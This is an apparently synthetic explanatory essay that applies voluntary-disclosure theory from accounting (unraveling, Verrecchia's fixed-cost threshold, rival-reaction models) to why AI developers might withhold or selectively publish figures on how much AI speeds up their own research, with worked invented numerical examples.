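# Proprietary costs and the partial disclosure of AI research speedup figures

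## What a speedup figure is and why a developer might withhold a good one

A speedup figure is any published number for how much AI accelerates a developer's own AI research, such as "twice as fast" or "our engineers save ten hours a week". Companies that build large AI systems also use them in their research to write code for experiments, run the experiments, read the results and suggest what to try next. A company can try to measure how much faster, if at all, this makes its research.

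A developer with a good speedup figure has obvious reasons to publish it. Investors will pay more for a company whose research is pulling ahead, and researchers would rather work there. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose fourteen ways to track how far AI has taken over AI research, and they expect some companies to volunteer good survey results for recruiting and marketing. Yet they also find large gaps in the public evidence, and developers keep much of what they know to themselves. Withholding a good figure is harder to explain than withholding a bad one, though even the bad case is less simple than it looks. Accounting researchers developed disclosure theory to study this kind of silence in firms deciding what to tell the stock market. The theory starts from an argument that withholding information should not work at all.

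### Three meanings of speedup

People use "speedup" for at least three quantities. The first is task speed, or how much less time a person needs for a given piece of work, such as debugging a training script. The second is output per researcher, or how much more finished research each person produces in a month across all their work. The third is the speed of AI progress, or how much sooner the developer reaches a given level of capability than it would have without AI help. For surveys of research staff, Chan and colleagues suggest asking for the percentage speed-up on a particular task and, in a separate question, how much faster the respondent expects AI progress to be over the next six months because of AI tools.

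A speedup on one task is easily confused with a speedup on the whole project, which can be much smaller. Suppose a project takes 100 working days, 50 of them spent coding. If AI tools make the coding 10 times faster and leave the rest unchanged, coding takes 5 days and the project takes 55, so the project is about 1.8 times faster (100/55). Averaging the two speedups, 10 and 1, would give 5.5, which is about three times too high. Even if coding took no time, the other 50 days would remain, so the project could be at most twice as fast. In general, if a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster, which is known as Amdahl's law.

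If researchers' time divides up the way the project does, 1.8x is the gain in output per researcher. Progress also depends on other things, most obviously computing power for experiments. Suppose a team used to design 10 experiments a month and now designs 18, but its share of the computers can run only 12. It gets 12 results a month, a gain of 1.2x. Progress depends on headcount too. If the developer lays off half the team, the rest will design 9 experiments a month, which is fewer than the full team designed before the speedup, even though each remaining researcher designs more.

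The gap can also close suddenly. Chan and colleagues point out that a company could automate most of the tasks in AI research and still be slowed by one activity that needs people, such as setting the overall direction. Automating that last activity might speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. In the 100-day project, making the other 50 days ten times faster would raise the overall speedup from 1.8x to 10x.

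A developer can therefore choose among several accurate figures. The company in the example could publish 10x, 1.8x or 1.2x, since each measures something different.

### Three kinds of information

A developer knows more than the size of its speedup, whichever meaning of speedup is used. Three kinds of information matter when considering which disclosures could harm it. The examples here are all invented.

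An aggregate multiplier, such as "AI makes our research twice as fast", is a single speedup figure for a whole research organisation, without a breakdown by method or stage.

A technique is a specific method, tool or workflow that produces part of the speedup. For example, AI agents might test every proposed change to the training recipe each night on a model one-fiftieth of the full size, and a person might review only the best tenth of the changes in the morning.

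Compute allocation is how a developer divides its computing power among different uses. For example, a developer might use 35% for training, 20% for experiments, 15% for internal agents, 5% for safety work and 25% for customers.

A rival could use the multiplier to learn that the approach is worthwhile, the technique to decide what to build, and the allocation to see which work the developer is prioritizing. Chan and colleagues rate the commercial sensitivity of each of their metrics, with staff-reported productivity gains at "low" and the distribution of compute at "high". Their metrics do not include techniques. The ratings are outside researchers' judgement, not a measurement of anyone's losses, but they are a reason to doubt any argument that treats "speedup information" as a single category.

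### Unraveling

Four hypothetical developers, A, B, C and D, have aggregate multipliers of 2.8x, 1.5x, 1.1x and 1.0x. Investors would pay $100 billion for a company with no speedup and proportionally more for a faster one, so if they knew each company's multiplier, they would value the four at $280 billion, $150 billion, $110 billion and $100 billion. Each company knows its own multiplier. Investors know the four multipliers but not which company has which.

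Suppose nobody publishes. Investors cannot tell the companies apart, so they pay the average, $160 billion, for each. This benefits B, C and D, but A publishes its figure because doing so raises its price to $280 billion. Investors then know that a silent company is not A, and the average of the other three is only $120 billion. B would now do better by publishing too, and once it does, the same is true of C.

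| Companies still silent | Price of a silent company | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | $160 billion | A, worth $280 billion |
| B, C, D | $120 billion | B, worth $150 billion |
| C, D | $105 billion | C, worth $110 billion |
| D | $100 billion | nobody |

D can publish or not. Investors have worked out what it is worth either way.

Economists call this unraveling. When disclosure is free and truthful, every firm but the worst discloses, because readers take silence as bad news. The rounds in the table are steps in the reasoning. No time has to pass between them, and investors can work through them all before any firm publishes anything.

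The result does not depend on the particular numbers, as Smith shows with a short proof in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides. If investors pay a price P for any company that stays silent, every company worth more than P will publish. The silent companies are then worth P or less, and their average value is below P unless they are all worth exactly P. Investors who pay P are therefore overpaying, so the price has to fall, and it can settle only at the value of the worst company. Smith illustrates this with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, the expected average of a silent student is 2.9. Everyone above 2.9 then reveals their grades, which lowers the expected average to 2.45, and the process repeats.

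The economist Sanford Grossman gave one of the classic statements of the result in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981). His example is a merchant who sells apples in closed boxes. Buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds up to 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing, or something vague such as "at least six", but may not lie. A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. Surprisingly, the buyer can work this out even though the seller is a monopolist they will never meet again, with no competitor to expose what the seller leaves out and no past record to learn from.

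Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal any of them, but cannot misreport them. If reporting costs nothing and the buyer can detect that the salesman is withholding data, the buyer's best policy is what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that whatever is missing is very bad. The salesman then does best to report everything.

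Grossman and Milgrom wrote about ordinary sellers and buyers, so applying their argument to AI developers is an inference. A developer that publishes a true task figure of 10x is being as vague about its overall progress as a seller who says "at least six apples". That progress could be 10 times faster or hardly faster at all. A reader who follows Grossman should assume it is hardly faster, because a developer with an impressive overall figure would have published that one. Real investors may well be less skeptical, in which case the task figure gives the developer some credit it has not earned.

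### What the argument assumes

Grossman's unraveling argument requires that both disclosing and verifying a claim cost almost nothing. He contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers, which a patient could judge only after something like four years of medical school. The doctor could instead say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world," which is easy to say but impossible to check. An aggregate multiplier seems closer to the doctor's boast than to the diamond's weight. Chan and colleagues warn that outsiders might find it difficult to verify metrics that companies collect internally, and that two companies could define their task categories differently.

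It also requires that firms not lie, though they may stay silent or be vague. In Grossman's model, a warranty or a law against fraud can keep them truthful. Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, a survey of the field, says that accounting researchers usually justify this assumption by pointing to the threat of lawsuits and the damage to a manager's career, but concedes that honesty is harder to assess for statements about the future. A developer's forecast of next year's speedup would be such a statement. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could understate, rather than exaggerate, how much they have automated, for fear of government intervention.

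Readers must also know that the firm has the information. If they are unsure, a company with bad news can pass for a company with no news. Suppose the example also includes four developers that have never measured their speedup and so have nothing to publish. Investors would value a company they knew had not measured at the average, $160 billion, but they cannot distinguish it from one that is withholding a figure. If C and D stay silent, the silent group has six members with an average value of about $142 billion. That is far more than either C or D is worth, so neither publishes. B is worth $150 billion, so it still does. Smith credits the general version of this model to Dye and to Jung and Kwon, and shows that the cut-off for publishing always falls below the average firm, so this kind of doubt helps only companies with worse than average news to stay silent. It can explain why a developer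 with a poor speedup says nothing, but not why A would. The doubt probably also fades over time, since investors are unlikely to believe that a developer that published a figure last year does not measure its speedup.

All of this assumes that the firm wants a high valuation now. Verrecchia calls relying on this assumption the "thorniest problem" with the early accounting models, because managers who chase today's share price may harm the company's future. He also gives reasons why they might chase it anyway, such as plans to issue new shares or to pay for acquisitions with the firm's own stock. The first reason fits a developer that has to keep raising money for computing power reasonably well.

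### Proprietary cost

A proprietary cost is the fall in a firm's future profits caused by others learning the information it discloses. Disclosure is therefore not always free, even when a number takes no effort to calculate, print or check, because a rival may use it to copy a method, spend more on the same line of research, or enter a market it would have left alone. Verrecchia notes that several kinds of cost could keep information private and judges this one "arguably the most compelling".

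The definition is narrower than the everyday idea of sensitive information. It excludes the staff time spent measuring a speedup, and it excludes the drop in valuation when a company admits to a weak figure, which is only investors correcting their price. The "others" are mostly competitors, but the word also covers a regulator or supplier whose response to the news reduces profits. A proprietary cost is distinctive because it can arise from disclosing good news. A's 2.8x multiplier raises its valuation but may also lead B to invest heavily in research agents.

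The developer then has to weigh one effect against the other, and the balance differs between companies. Once A and B have published, C gains only $5 billion by publishing too, so a proprietary cost of $6 billion would keep it from publishing. The unraveling would stop there, with C and D both priced at $105 billion.

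## How a fixed disclosure cost keeps moderately good news private

A $6 billion cost kept developer C silent in an example where investors knew which four multipliers existed. In practice, investors would know only a rough range and would have to guess where a silent company falls within it. Robert Verrecchia analyzed this case in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), the standard model of costly disclosure, although Smith gives Jovanovic (1982) part of the credit. C's news was fairly poor, but in Verrecchia's model a company with better-than-average news can also stay silent, even when investors know it is withholding something and lower their valuation of it.

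### Verrecchia's model

*Discretionary Disclosure*, Zhu's (2015) lecture slides on the paper, lays out the order of moves. A manager receives a signal, which here could be a measured speedup, about the firm's eventual value. Traders do not see the signal, but they know that the manager has one, what values it could take, how likely each value is, and what disclosure would cost. The manager wants traders to set the highest possible price, and either publishes the signal truthfully or says nothing. The traders then set the price, and later the firm pays out its true value.

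If the manager publishes a signal y, the price is

price after disclosure = E[value | y] − c − (deduction for the remaining risk)

where E[value | y] means the expected value of the firm given y, and c is the disclosure cost. Traders subtract c immediately, even if rivals will take years to exploit the information, because they can see the loss coming.

If the manager says nothing, traders infer that the signal was not good enough to publish. The price is then

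price after silence = E[value | y is at or below x*] − (deduction for the remaining risk)

where x* is the disclosure threshold, the value of the news at which the firm is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. Silence avoids the cost, but it puts the firm in a group with every other firm below the threshold. Traders cannot tell whether a silent firm has bad news or has good news that was not worth the cost of publishing.

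Risk-averse traders deduct more for risk when a firm stays silent, because they know less about it. The deduction also grows as the threshold rises, since silent firms' news then covers a wider range. Traders therefore pay less for a silent firm both because its news is worse on average and because it is more uncertain. This leads some firms to publish news they would otherwise have withheld.

Verrecchia proved that if the firm's value and the error in the manager's signal are both normally distributed, any positive cost produces exactly one disclosure threshold. As the cost approaches zero, the threshold falls without limit, and at zero every firm publishes, as in unraveling. With a positive cost, the result is a partial disclosure equilibrium, a stable outcome in which firms publish some news and withhold the rest, and readers interpret silence correctly on average.

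### Deriving the threshold

The algebra is much simpler if traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about expected value, and if the manager's signal x is the firm's value before any disclosure cost. A firm that publishes is then priced at x − c. A silent firm is priced at the average of all silent firms, E[x | x ≤ x*]. A firm exactly at the threshold gets the same price either way, so x* − c = E[x | x ≤ x*], or

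x* − E[x | x ≤ x*] = c

The left-hand side is the gap in value between the best silent firm and the average silent firm, which is also what the best silent firm would gain if it could prove its value for free. If disclosure is free, this gap has to close, which is called unraveling. A gap of c can last when disclosure costs c, because the cost would cancel the best silent firm's whole gain.

Smith uses the same equation to show when a threshold exists. Suppose the news lies between a lowest value a and a highest value b, with an average of μ. If the threshold is a, the gap is zero, which is less than c. If the threshold is b, every firm stays silent and the gap is b − μ. So if c is smaller than b − μ, the gap must equal c at some threshold between a and b. If c is larger, even the firm with the best possible news would lose by publishing, so nobody publishes.

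There could be more than one such point if the news follows an oddly shaped distribution, but not if the distribution is log-concave, a condition that covers the bell curve and the case where every value in a range is equally likely. Raising the threshold by one unit then raises the average of the silent firms by less than one unit, so the gap between the two keeps widening and can equal c only once.

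### An example with a 2.2x threshold

This example uses invented numbers, and applying Verrecchia's model to speedup figures is an inference. Investors believe a developer's aggregate multiplier is equally likely to be anywhere from 1x to 3x, with an average of 2x. They value each 1.0 of speedup at $10 billion, so a developer with a known speedup of 2x is worth $20 billion to them. Publishing the multiplier costs the developer $6 billion in future profits, which equals the value of 0.6 of speedup.

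When every speedup is equally likely, the average speedup among silent developers is halfway between 1 and the threshold. The equation becomes x* − (1 + x*)/2 = 0.6, which gives x* = 2.2. Developers above 2.2x publish their figures and those below stay silent, so investors value each silent developer at $16 billion, as if its speedup were 1.6x.

Investors value a developer with a 2.1x speedup at $15 billion if it publishes the figure ($21 billion less the $6 billion disclosure cost) and at $16 billion if it stays silent. The developer therefore stays silent, even though its speedup is better than average and investors take its silence to mean a speedup well below average.

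The threshold can also be reached in rounds, like the unraveling in the earlier example. If everyone starts out silent, a silent developer is valued at $20 billion, and developers above 2.6x gain by publishing. The rest then average 1.8x, so those above 2.4x publish. The average falls to 1.7x, and those above 2.3x publish. Each round lowers the threshold by half as much as the one before, until it settles at 2.2x. If disclosure were free, the threshold would fall to 1x.

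Sixty percent of developers stay silent, and one in six of those has an above-average speedup. Investors value the silent group correctly on average but misvalue most of its members. They undervalue the 2.1x developer by $5 billion and overvalue one at 1.1x by the same amount. Milgrom's "extreme skepticism" would be a mistake here, because a reader who learns that a developer is withholding its figure should lower their estimate only from 2x to 1.6x.

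If investors are risk-averse, the 2.1x developer may publish after all. They might take a further $1 billion off the price of any silent developer because they are less sure what it is worth. That would lower the threshold to 2.0x, just as cutting the disclosure cost by $1 billion would.

### When multipliers follow a bell curve

A flat range is convenient but unrealistic, since middling speedups are probably more common than extreme ones. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, let z be the number of standard deviations by which the threshold exceeds the mean. The average of everything below the threshold is μ − σφ(z)/Φ(z), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ is the share of the curve lying below z. Putting this into the threshold equation gives

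z + φ(z)/Φ(z) = c/σ

so only the size of the cost relative to the spread matters. With a cost of half a standard deviation, z is about −1.13 and about 13% of firms stay silent. With a cost of one full standard deviation, z is about 0.48 and about 68% stay silent. Doubling the cost has multiplied the silent group by five.

Suppose the average speedup multiplier is still 2x and a difference of one standard deviation, 0.5x, is worth $5 billion. If disclosure costs $2.5 billion, the threshold for disclosing is about 1.43x, and investors infer a speedup of about 1.18x from silence. If disclosure costs $5 billion, the threshold rises to about 2.24x and the inferred speedup to about 1.74x.

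At the lower cost, only developers with poor news stay silent. The threshold reaches the average (z = 0) when the cost is about 0.8 standard deviations, or $4 billion in this case. Below that cost, Verrecchia's model can explain why a developer hides a weak speedup but not why it hides a good one. The model can explain hiding a good speedup only if publishing helps rivals a lot relative to how much speedups vary between developers, and nobody outside the developers has good numbers for either quantity.

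When disclosure costs are low, fewer developers stay silent under the bell curve than under the flat range. A $2.5 billion cost keeps 25% of developers silent in the flat example and 13% here, although the two spreads are similar. A bell curve has a long, thin lower tail, so if only the worst developers are silent, silence suggests a very bad multiplier, and a developer will pay a fair amount to avoid suggesting that. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that with a heavy enough lower tail every firm may publish despite a positive cost, and criticises the common claim that disclosure costs automatically lead to withholding. This exception probably matters little for multipliers. AI tools might slow a developer's research somewhat, but the developer can stop using them, so extremely bad multipliers should be rare.

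### What moves the threshold

In the flat example, the threshold rises by twice as much as the cost. Each developer that joins the silent group is better than the group's average, so outsiders value silent developers more highly, and more developers stay silent.

| Cost of publishing | Threshold | Investors read silence as | Share silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1.0x | 1.0x | none |
| $3 billion | 1.6x | 1.3x | 30% |
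| $5 billion | 2.0x | 1.5x | 50% |
| $6 billion | 2.2x | 1.6x | 60% |
| $8 billion | 2.6x | 1.8x | 80% |
| $10 billion | 3.0x | 2.0x | everyone |

The cost may also fall over time, as rivals learn the same information on their own. Zhu notes that this could help explain why firms report some accounting numbers late. If the cost in the example falls from $6 billion to $5 billion in a year, the 2.1x developer will then publish its old figure, and outsiders who take it as current will be a year behind.

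Unlike a higher cost, a higher value for good news lowers the disclosure threshold. If investors came to value each 1.0 of speedup at $20 billion and the cost stayed at $6 billion, the threshold would fall from 2.2x to 1.6x. A boom in which investors pay more for research speed should therefore increase disclosure, unless it also makes the figures more useful to rivals.

Developers also tend to disclose more when investors are more uncertain about them. If investors thought the multiplier could be anything from 0.5x to 3.5x, with the same average of 2x, the threshold would fall to 1.7x and only 40% of developers would stay silent. If investors had narrowed the range to between 1.5x and 2.5x, nobody would publish, because the best developer is worth only $5 billion more than the average one and publishing costs $6 billion.

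The finding that wider uncertainty leads to more disclosure is less secure than the effect of cost. In his 2001 survey, Verrecchia works through a version in which a manufacturer has news about demand for its product. Wider uncertainty generally leads to more disclosure there too, but the result can fail when the cost is very small and the news can move the product's price by more than half its usual level. He also cites models by Penno and Dye with the opposite prediction. The result also depends on the cost being a fixed sum. Smith shows that the spread of a normal distribution does not affect how often firms disclose in the model where disclosure has no cost and firms stay silent because readers doubt that the firms have any information.

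Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor (2020), in *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined*, question whether the cost and the uncertainty are separate. In their setting, firms that know more than the market also face higher disclosure costs. This link seems plausible for AI research, where the methods investors understand least may also be the ones rivals have yet to discover. In the flat example, if the cost grew in proportion to the range, 60% of developers would stay silent however wide the range became.

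When the disclosure cost is fixed, more precise information lowers the threshold for disclosure, because withholding it hurts the firm more. *Discretionary Disclosure: A Note* (Richardson, 2001) attributes this result to *Information quality and discretionary disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1990). Suppose a developer's speedup figure comes from a quick staff survey whose likely error is as large as the investors' own uncertainty. Investors should then move only halfway from their previous estimate to the published figure. Even a 3x result would raise their estimate only from 2x to 2.5x, adding $5 billion to the price at a cost of $6 billion, so the developer would keep it private. The same result from a careful experiment would be worth publishing.

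### Why firms would rather promise silence in advance

Before a developer in the flat example measures its speedup, it has a 60% chance of staying silent and a 40% chance of publishing, if it chooses after seeing the figure. Silent developers are priced at $16 billion. Those that publish have an average multiplier of 2.6x, so they are worth $26 billion on average, or $20 billion after the disclosure cost. The expected price is therefore 0.6 × $16 billion + 0.4 × $20 billion = $17.6 billion.

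If the company could bind itself never to publish, investors would learn nothing from its silence and would price it at the average of $20 billion. Being free to publish lowers its expected price by $2.4 billion, because it has a 40% chance of publishing and publishing costs $6 billion. A binding promise always to publish would be worse still, with an expected price of $14 billion.

The $2.4 billion is lost to the disclosure cost. Publishing cannot raise the average price, because the silent developers lose whatever the good ones gain by publishing. Smith calls the disclosure cost a deadweight loss to the firm, but adds that society may not lose anything if the cost is proprietary, since other firms can benefit from the information. For example, a rival can benefit by copying a better research method.

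In *Risk Disclosures with Asymmetric Information and Costly Investment in Information Technology*, Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter attribute this advance preference for silence to Verrecchia's 1983 and 1990 papers. They note that it conflicts with what managers do once they have the figures, when those with favorable news publish it. If investors believed a promise of silence and priced every developer at $20 billion, any developer above 2.6x would do better by breaking the promise. Investors would then discount the developers that kept it, and the disclosure threshold would fall, round by round, to 2.2x again.

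A higher disclosure cost can reduce the expected loss. In the flat example, the expected loss peaks at $2.5 billion, when publishing costs $5 billion. It falls to $1.6 billion when publishing costs $8 billion, because so few developers publish. At $10 billion nobody publishes, so the expected loss is zero.

Verrecchia treats the preference for silence as a challenge to the whole approach. He suggests that perhaps shareholders should write a contract that forbids the manager to disclose voluntarily, and that they could also forbid collecting the information, to remove the temptation. The usual reply is that firms cannot make such a promise binding, but he thinks this reply has little to support it beyond convenience. If managers keep their discretion, he argues, the relationship between managers and owners must involve some problem that the model leaves out.

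Forbidding the measurement seems a poor option for an AI developer, because it needs to know which tools speed up its research, if only to decide how much computing power to give them. A general policy of not commenting on internal productivity is more practical, but the developer would have to stick to it even in a year when its multiplier was 2.9x and it needed to raise money.

### If investors are unsure that the figure exists

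Doubt about whether a developer has a figure cannot by itself keep a better-than-average speedup private, but it matters more when publishing also has a cost. *Random Disclosure Costs* includes an equation for a firm that has no information with probability q and faces a fixed cost if it discloses. Suppose that a quarter of the developers in the flat example have never measured their speedup. Investors now read silence as about 1.8x, because some silent developers are average ones with no figure to report. The threshold rises from 2.2x to about 2.4x. A developer at 2.3x can now stay silent, though it would have published if investors were certain that it had a figure.

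It seems especially hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer has a speedup figure to disclose. A public company can hardly claim not to know its revenue, but a developer could credibly say that it has never calculated an overall speedup multiplier for its research organisation. It might have surveys, logs and experiments on particular tasks but not have combined them.

### If the published number is hard to interpret

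In Verrecchia's model, the manager either publishes a single signal in full or withholds it, and traders understand it perfectly. An AI developer can instead pick the most flattering of its speedup figures, and investors may misjudge what that figure means for overall progress. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) describes similar selectivity in the market for AI systems, rather than for AI companies' shares. It notes that suppliers can highlight favorable benchmarks and under-report limitations, and that unraveling is often incomplete in practice.

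Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing*, find that publishing can become more attractive when investors read reports imprecisely. In their model, the firm knows its own value exactly and pays a cost to publish, and investors then receive a blurred version of what it published. Since investors can't read the report precisely, they also rely on the fact that the firm chose to publish. A firm whose value barely justifies the cost of publishing benefits, because investors partly confuse it with better firms.

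In the extreme case, investors can see that a developer has published a speedup figure but cannot interpret it. In the flat example, developers above any given threshold are worth $10 billion more on average than those below it. Publishing costs only $6 billion, so the developer at the threshold always prefers to publish, and the threshold falls until everyone does. Investors' difficulty in interpreting a figure can therefore encourage publishing. In the staff survey, investors could read the result perfectly well, but the developer did not know its own true speedup, and that kind of uncertainty discourages publishing.

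In the same extreme case, the bell curve makes the difference between the average publisher and the average silent firm smallest, at about 1.6 standard deviations, when the threshold is at the mean. The difference grows as the threshold moves toward either tail, so a cost above this minimum fits two thresholds, a high one where few firms publish and a low one where nearly all do. At the low threshold, a higher cost leads to more disclosure. Only firms with very bad news are silent there, and when the cost rises, the firm at the threshold will still publish only if silence looks even worse, which requires the silent group to shrink.

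Bertomeu and colleagues also obtain two equilibria with milder noise, once the cost is high enough to prevent full disclosure. They suggest that this helps explain why studies do not consistently find less disclosure where proprietary costs are higher. They expect higher costs to reduce disclosure, as usually assumed, where firms generally disclose little. That is the better guess for speedup figures, given the gaps that Chan and colleagues found in the public evidence. But if publishing a multiplier became routine, a developer might feel obliged to publish its own, even at a cost that would previously have kept it from publishing.

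### If only the developer knows the cost

The least realistic assumption is probably that everyone knows the cost and that it is the same for every firm. The derivation does not depend on rivals, so an auditor's bill for $6 billion would produce the same threshold. This may be why Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter describe Verrecchia's early models as attaching a money cost to nonproprietary information, meaning information whose disclosure does not itself reduce the firm's future profits. Verrecchia himself calls the cost proprietary.

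A firm's proprietary cost depends on things that the firm understands better than investors do. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu and colleagues give the examples of whether competitors could easily replicate the firm's technology and whether its customers are captive. They therefore let the cost vary from firm to firm and assume that only the firm knows its own. A firm publishes if its value minus its cost is at least the price investors would put on it if it stayed silent, so firms with different costs have different thresholds. Verrecchia's model is the special case in which every firm has the same cost. If each firm's cost is either zero or infinite, the result is the model in which firms may have nothing to disclose, because a firm with no information stays silent just as a firm with an infinite cost does.

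Suppose half the developers in the flat example face a cost of $1.5 billion and the other half a cost of $10.5 billion, which still averages $6 billion, and investors don't know which developer is which. Investors now read silence as 1.75x, and the threshold for publishing is 1.9x for a developer with the low cost and 2.8x for one with the high cost. A developer at 1.95x whose methods are hard to copy publishes its slightly below-average figure, while one at 2.7x whose methods are easy to copy stays silent, so observers would wrongly rank the first above the second. About 68% of developers stay silent, up from 60%, although the average cost is the same.

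Bertomeu and colleagues tested their model on companies' forecasts of their own earnings and estimated that the cost of disclosure is high on average and varies a good deal. They also found many forecasts of bad news, which they say the classical models would rule out. That seems too strong, since a small fixed cost also leads firms to publish some below-average news, as the 1.6x threshold at $3 billion shows. Still, a sharp cut-off below which nobody publishes follows only if every firm faces the same cost. Companies issue earnings forecasts often, and investors can later check them against results. Speedup figures are rarer and much harder to check, and there are too few developers to make a similar estimate.

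In the example with two costs, a developer's multiplier did not affect which cost it faced. If rivals respond more strongly to better news, a developer at 2.9x is more likely to face the high cost than one at 1.5x.

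## When rivals' reactions set the cost, and the best news may be withheld

Verrecchia takes the cost of publishing as given. Nobody in his model does anything to cause the loss, and publishing a 3.0x figure costs a developer the same as publishing a 1.1x figure. Edmans, Heinle and Huang (2013), in *The Real Costs of Disclosure*, note that standard models assume a cost in this way, and they doubt the usual justifications. Sending information to shareholders was expensive by post but is cheap now, and firms already produce much of it for their own use or for tax. Edmans and colleagues accept that disclosing some information, such as the stage of a patent application, has a real cost because it helps competitors, but they think this cost is unlikely to matter when firms disclose earnings.

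A speedup figure seems to fall between a patent application and an earnings report, since it concerns research but contains no method. Publishing it could cost $6 billion or nothing, depending on what a rival would do differently after reading it, so the model has to include the rival.

### A rival that acts on what it learns

Wagenhofer (1990), in *Voluntary disclosure with a strategic opponent*, gives the firm two audiences. Investors use the news to value the firm, while an opponent, such as a competitor, uses it to decide whether to do something that hurts the firm. Suijs (1999), in *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent*, restates the model compactly. Only the firm knows its value, y. The opponent acts if it believes that y is at least some trigger value K, and its action costs the firm an amount Cp. Publishing is otherwise free, so

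price after disclosure = y if y is below K, and y − Cp if y is K or more

price after silence = average value of the silent firms, less Cp if that average is K or more

A firm with very good news would like to stay silent so that its opponent doesn't react. But if only such firms were silent, the opponent would infer good news from silence and act anyway. Silence therefore protects these firms only if some firms with bad news are silent too. In Wagenhofer's partial disclosure equilibrium, the firms with the worst news and those with news at or somewhat above K stay silent, and the firms in between publish.

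This equilibrium often does not exist, but full disclosure is always an equilibrium in Wagenhofer's model. If readers assume that a silent firm is the one that would get the lowest price by publishing, no firm can gain from silence. Suijs adds Verrecchia's fixed cost to the model and finds that full disclosure is then never an equilibrium, however small that cost is. The firm that would get the lowest price by publishing can save the fixed cost by staying silent, and readers cannot reasonably think it is worse than it is.

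### An example in which the fastest developers stay silent

In the flat example, multipliers are spread evenly from 1x to 3x and publishing costs $6 billion, so developers above 2.2x publish and those that stay silent are each valued at $16 billion. Suppose that publishing a figure of 2.8x or more also provokes a reaction that costs the developer another $8 billion. These numbers are still invented, and applying Suijs's model to speedup figures is an inference.

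Even a 3.0x developer would now be worth only $16 billion if it published ($30 billion − $6 billion − $8 billion). A silent developer was already worth $16 billion when no silent developer was above 2.2x, and it is worth more once the fastest developers also stay silent. So every developer at 2.8x or above stays silent.

Let d be the value, in billions of dollars, of a developer at the lower disclosure threshold. The silent group then consists of developers worth between 10 and d, who average (10 + d)/2, and developers worth between 28 and 30, who average 29. Values are evenly spread, so the two parts count in proportion to their widths, d − 10 and 2. The average silent developer is worth

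S = [(d − 10)(10 + d)/2 + 2 × 29] / (d − 8) = (d² + 16) / (2(d − 8))

A developer at the threshold gets the same price either way, so d − 6 = S. Multiplying out gives

d² − 28d + 80 = 0

and so d = 14 + √116, or about 24.8. Only developers between about 2.48x and 2.8x publish, and silence is worth about $18.8 billion. That corresponds to a speedup of 1.88x, well below the 2.8x that would provoke rivals, so they leave silent developers alone.

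| Multiplier | Price if published | Price if silent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | $9 billion | $18.8 billion | silent |
| 2.3x | $17 billion | $18.8 billion | silent |
| 2.6x | $20 billion | $18.8 billion | publish |
| 2.8x | $14 billion | $18.8 billion | silent |
| 3.0x | $16 billion | $18.8 billion | silent |

A developer with a 2.3x speedup faces no reaction from rivals and would have published its figure before the fastest developers went silent. When the fastest developers first join the silent group, the group's price rises from $16 billion to about $17.9 billion. Developers up to about 2.39x then prefer silence, and since they are better than the group's average, they raise the price again. The cutoff settles at 2.48x, with 84% of developers silent instead of 60%.

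About one in eight of the developers that don't publish is now faster than every developer that does. An observer who ranked developers by their published figures would put a 2.5x developer at the top, unaware of the 3.0x one.

Rivals never carry out the $8 billion reaction, because every developer that would provoke it withholds its figure. A search for developers that suffered after publishing would therefore find none, even though the threat keeps the best figures private. The threat also raises the average price of a developer from $17.6 billion to about $19.0 billion, because fewer developers pay the $6 billion to publish.

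### How much the result depends on the numbers

Developers withhold far more figures when they face both costs than when they face either one alone. With only the $6 billion fixed cost, they withhold just the figures below 2.2x. With only the $8 billion cost of rivals' reactions, they withhold nothing, because a developer with a 2.8x speedup can publish and still be valued at $20 billion, more than it would be worth if it stayed silent.

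Whether developers publish also depends on how much the reaction costs them, and the change is abrupt. If the reaction costs $5 billion, every developer with a speedup above 2.2x publishes, including those that provoke it. If it costs more than $6 billion, every developer above 2.8x hides its figure. Between about $5.2 billion and $6 billion, either outcome is possible, depending on what investors believe about silent developers.

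If the rival is slightly more sensitive, so that the $8 billion reaction starts at 2.6x instead of 2.8x, nobody publishes. A developer with a speedup just below 2.6x would be valued at almost $20 billion if it published, but at exactly $20 billion if it stayed silent along with everyone else. Suijs points out that total silence can occur in this way at a fixed cost too low to produce it in Verrecchia's model. In the flat example, Verrecchia's model requires a cost of $10 billion.

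The sharp trigger is the least convincing part of the model. It suits a rival with an all-or-nothing decision, such as whether to build a research division, and it might suit a regulator whose rules start at a set figure. Many reactions would instead grow with the published figure. If each extra dollar of value adds less than a dollar to the cost of the reaction, developers with better figures always get a higher price by publishing, so those with the best figures would not stay silent while those with middling figures published. All of them may still stay silent, however. If the cost of the reaction rose evenly from zero at 2.0x to $8 billion at 3.0x, no developer would publish, because none could get more than $16 billion by doing so.

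### When the threat is a new entrant

*Financial disclosure policy in an entry game* (Darrough and Stoughton, 1990) models an established firm that knows how good its market is and a company deciding whether to enter it. According to the summary in *Disclosure Policy and Competition* (Darrough, 1993), good news raises the firm's stock market value but may attract the entrant, while bad news lowers it but may deter entry. A firm with bad news therefore has the strongest reason to publish as a deterrent. Once firms with bad news publish, the entrant can take silence as a sign of a good market, so a firm with good news gains little protection by withholding it. When keeping entrants out matters enough, the only equilibrium is full disclosure.

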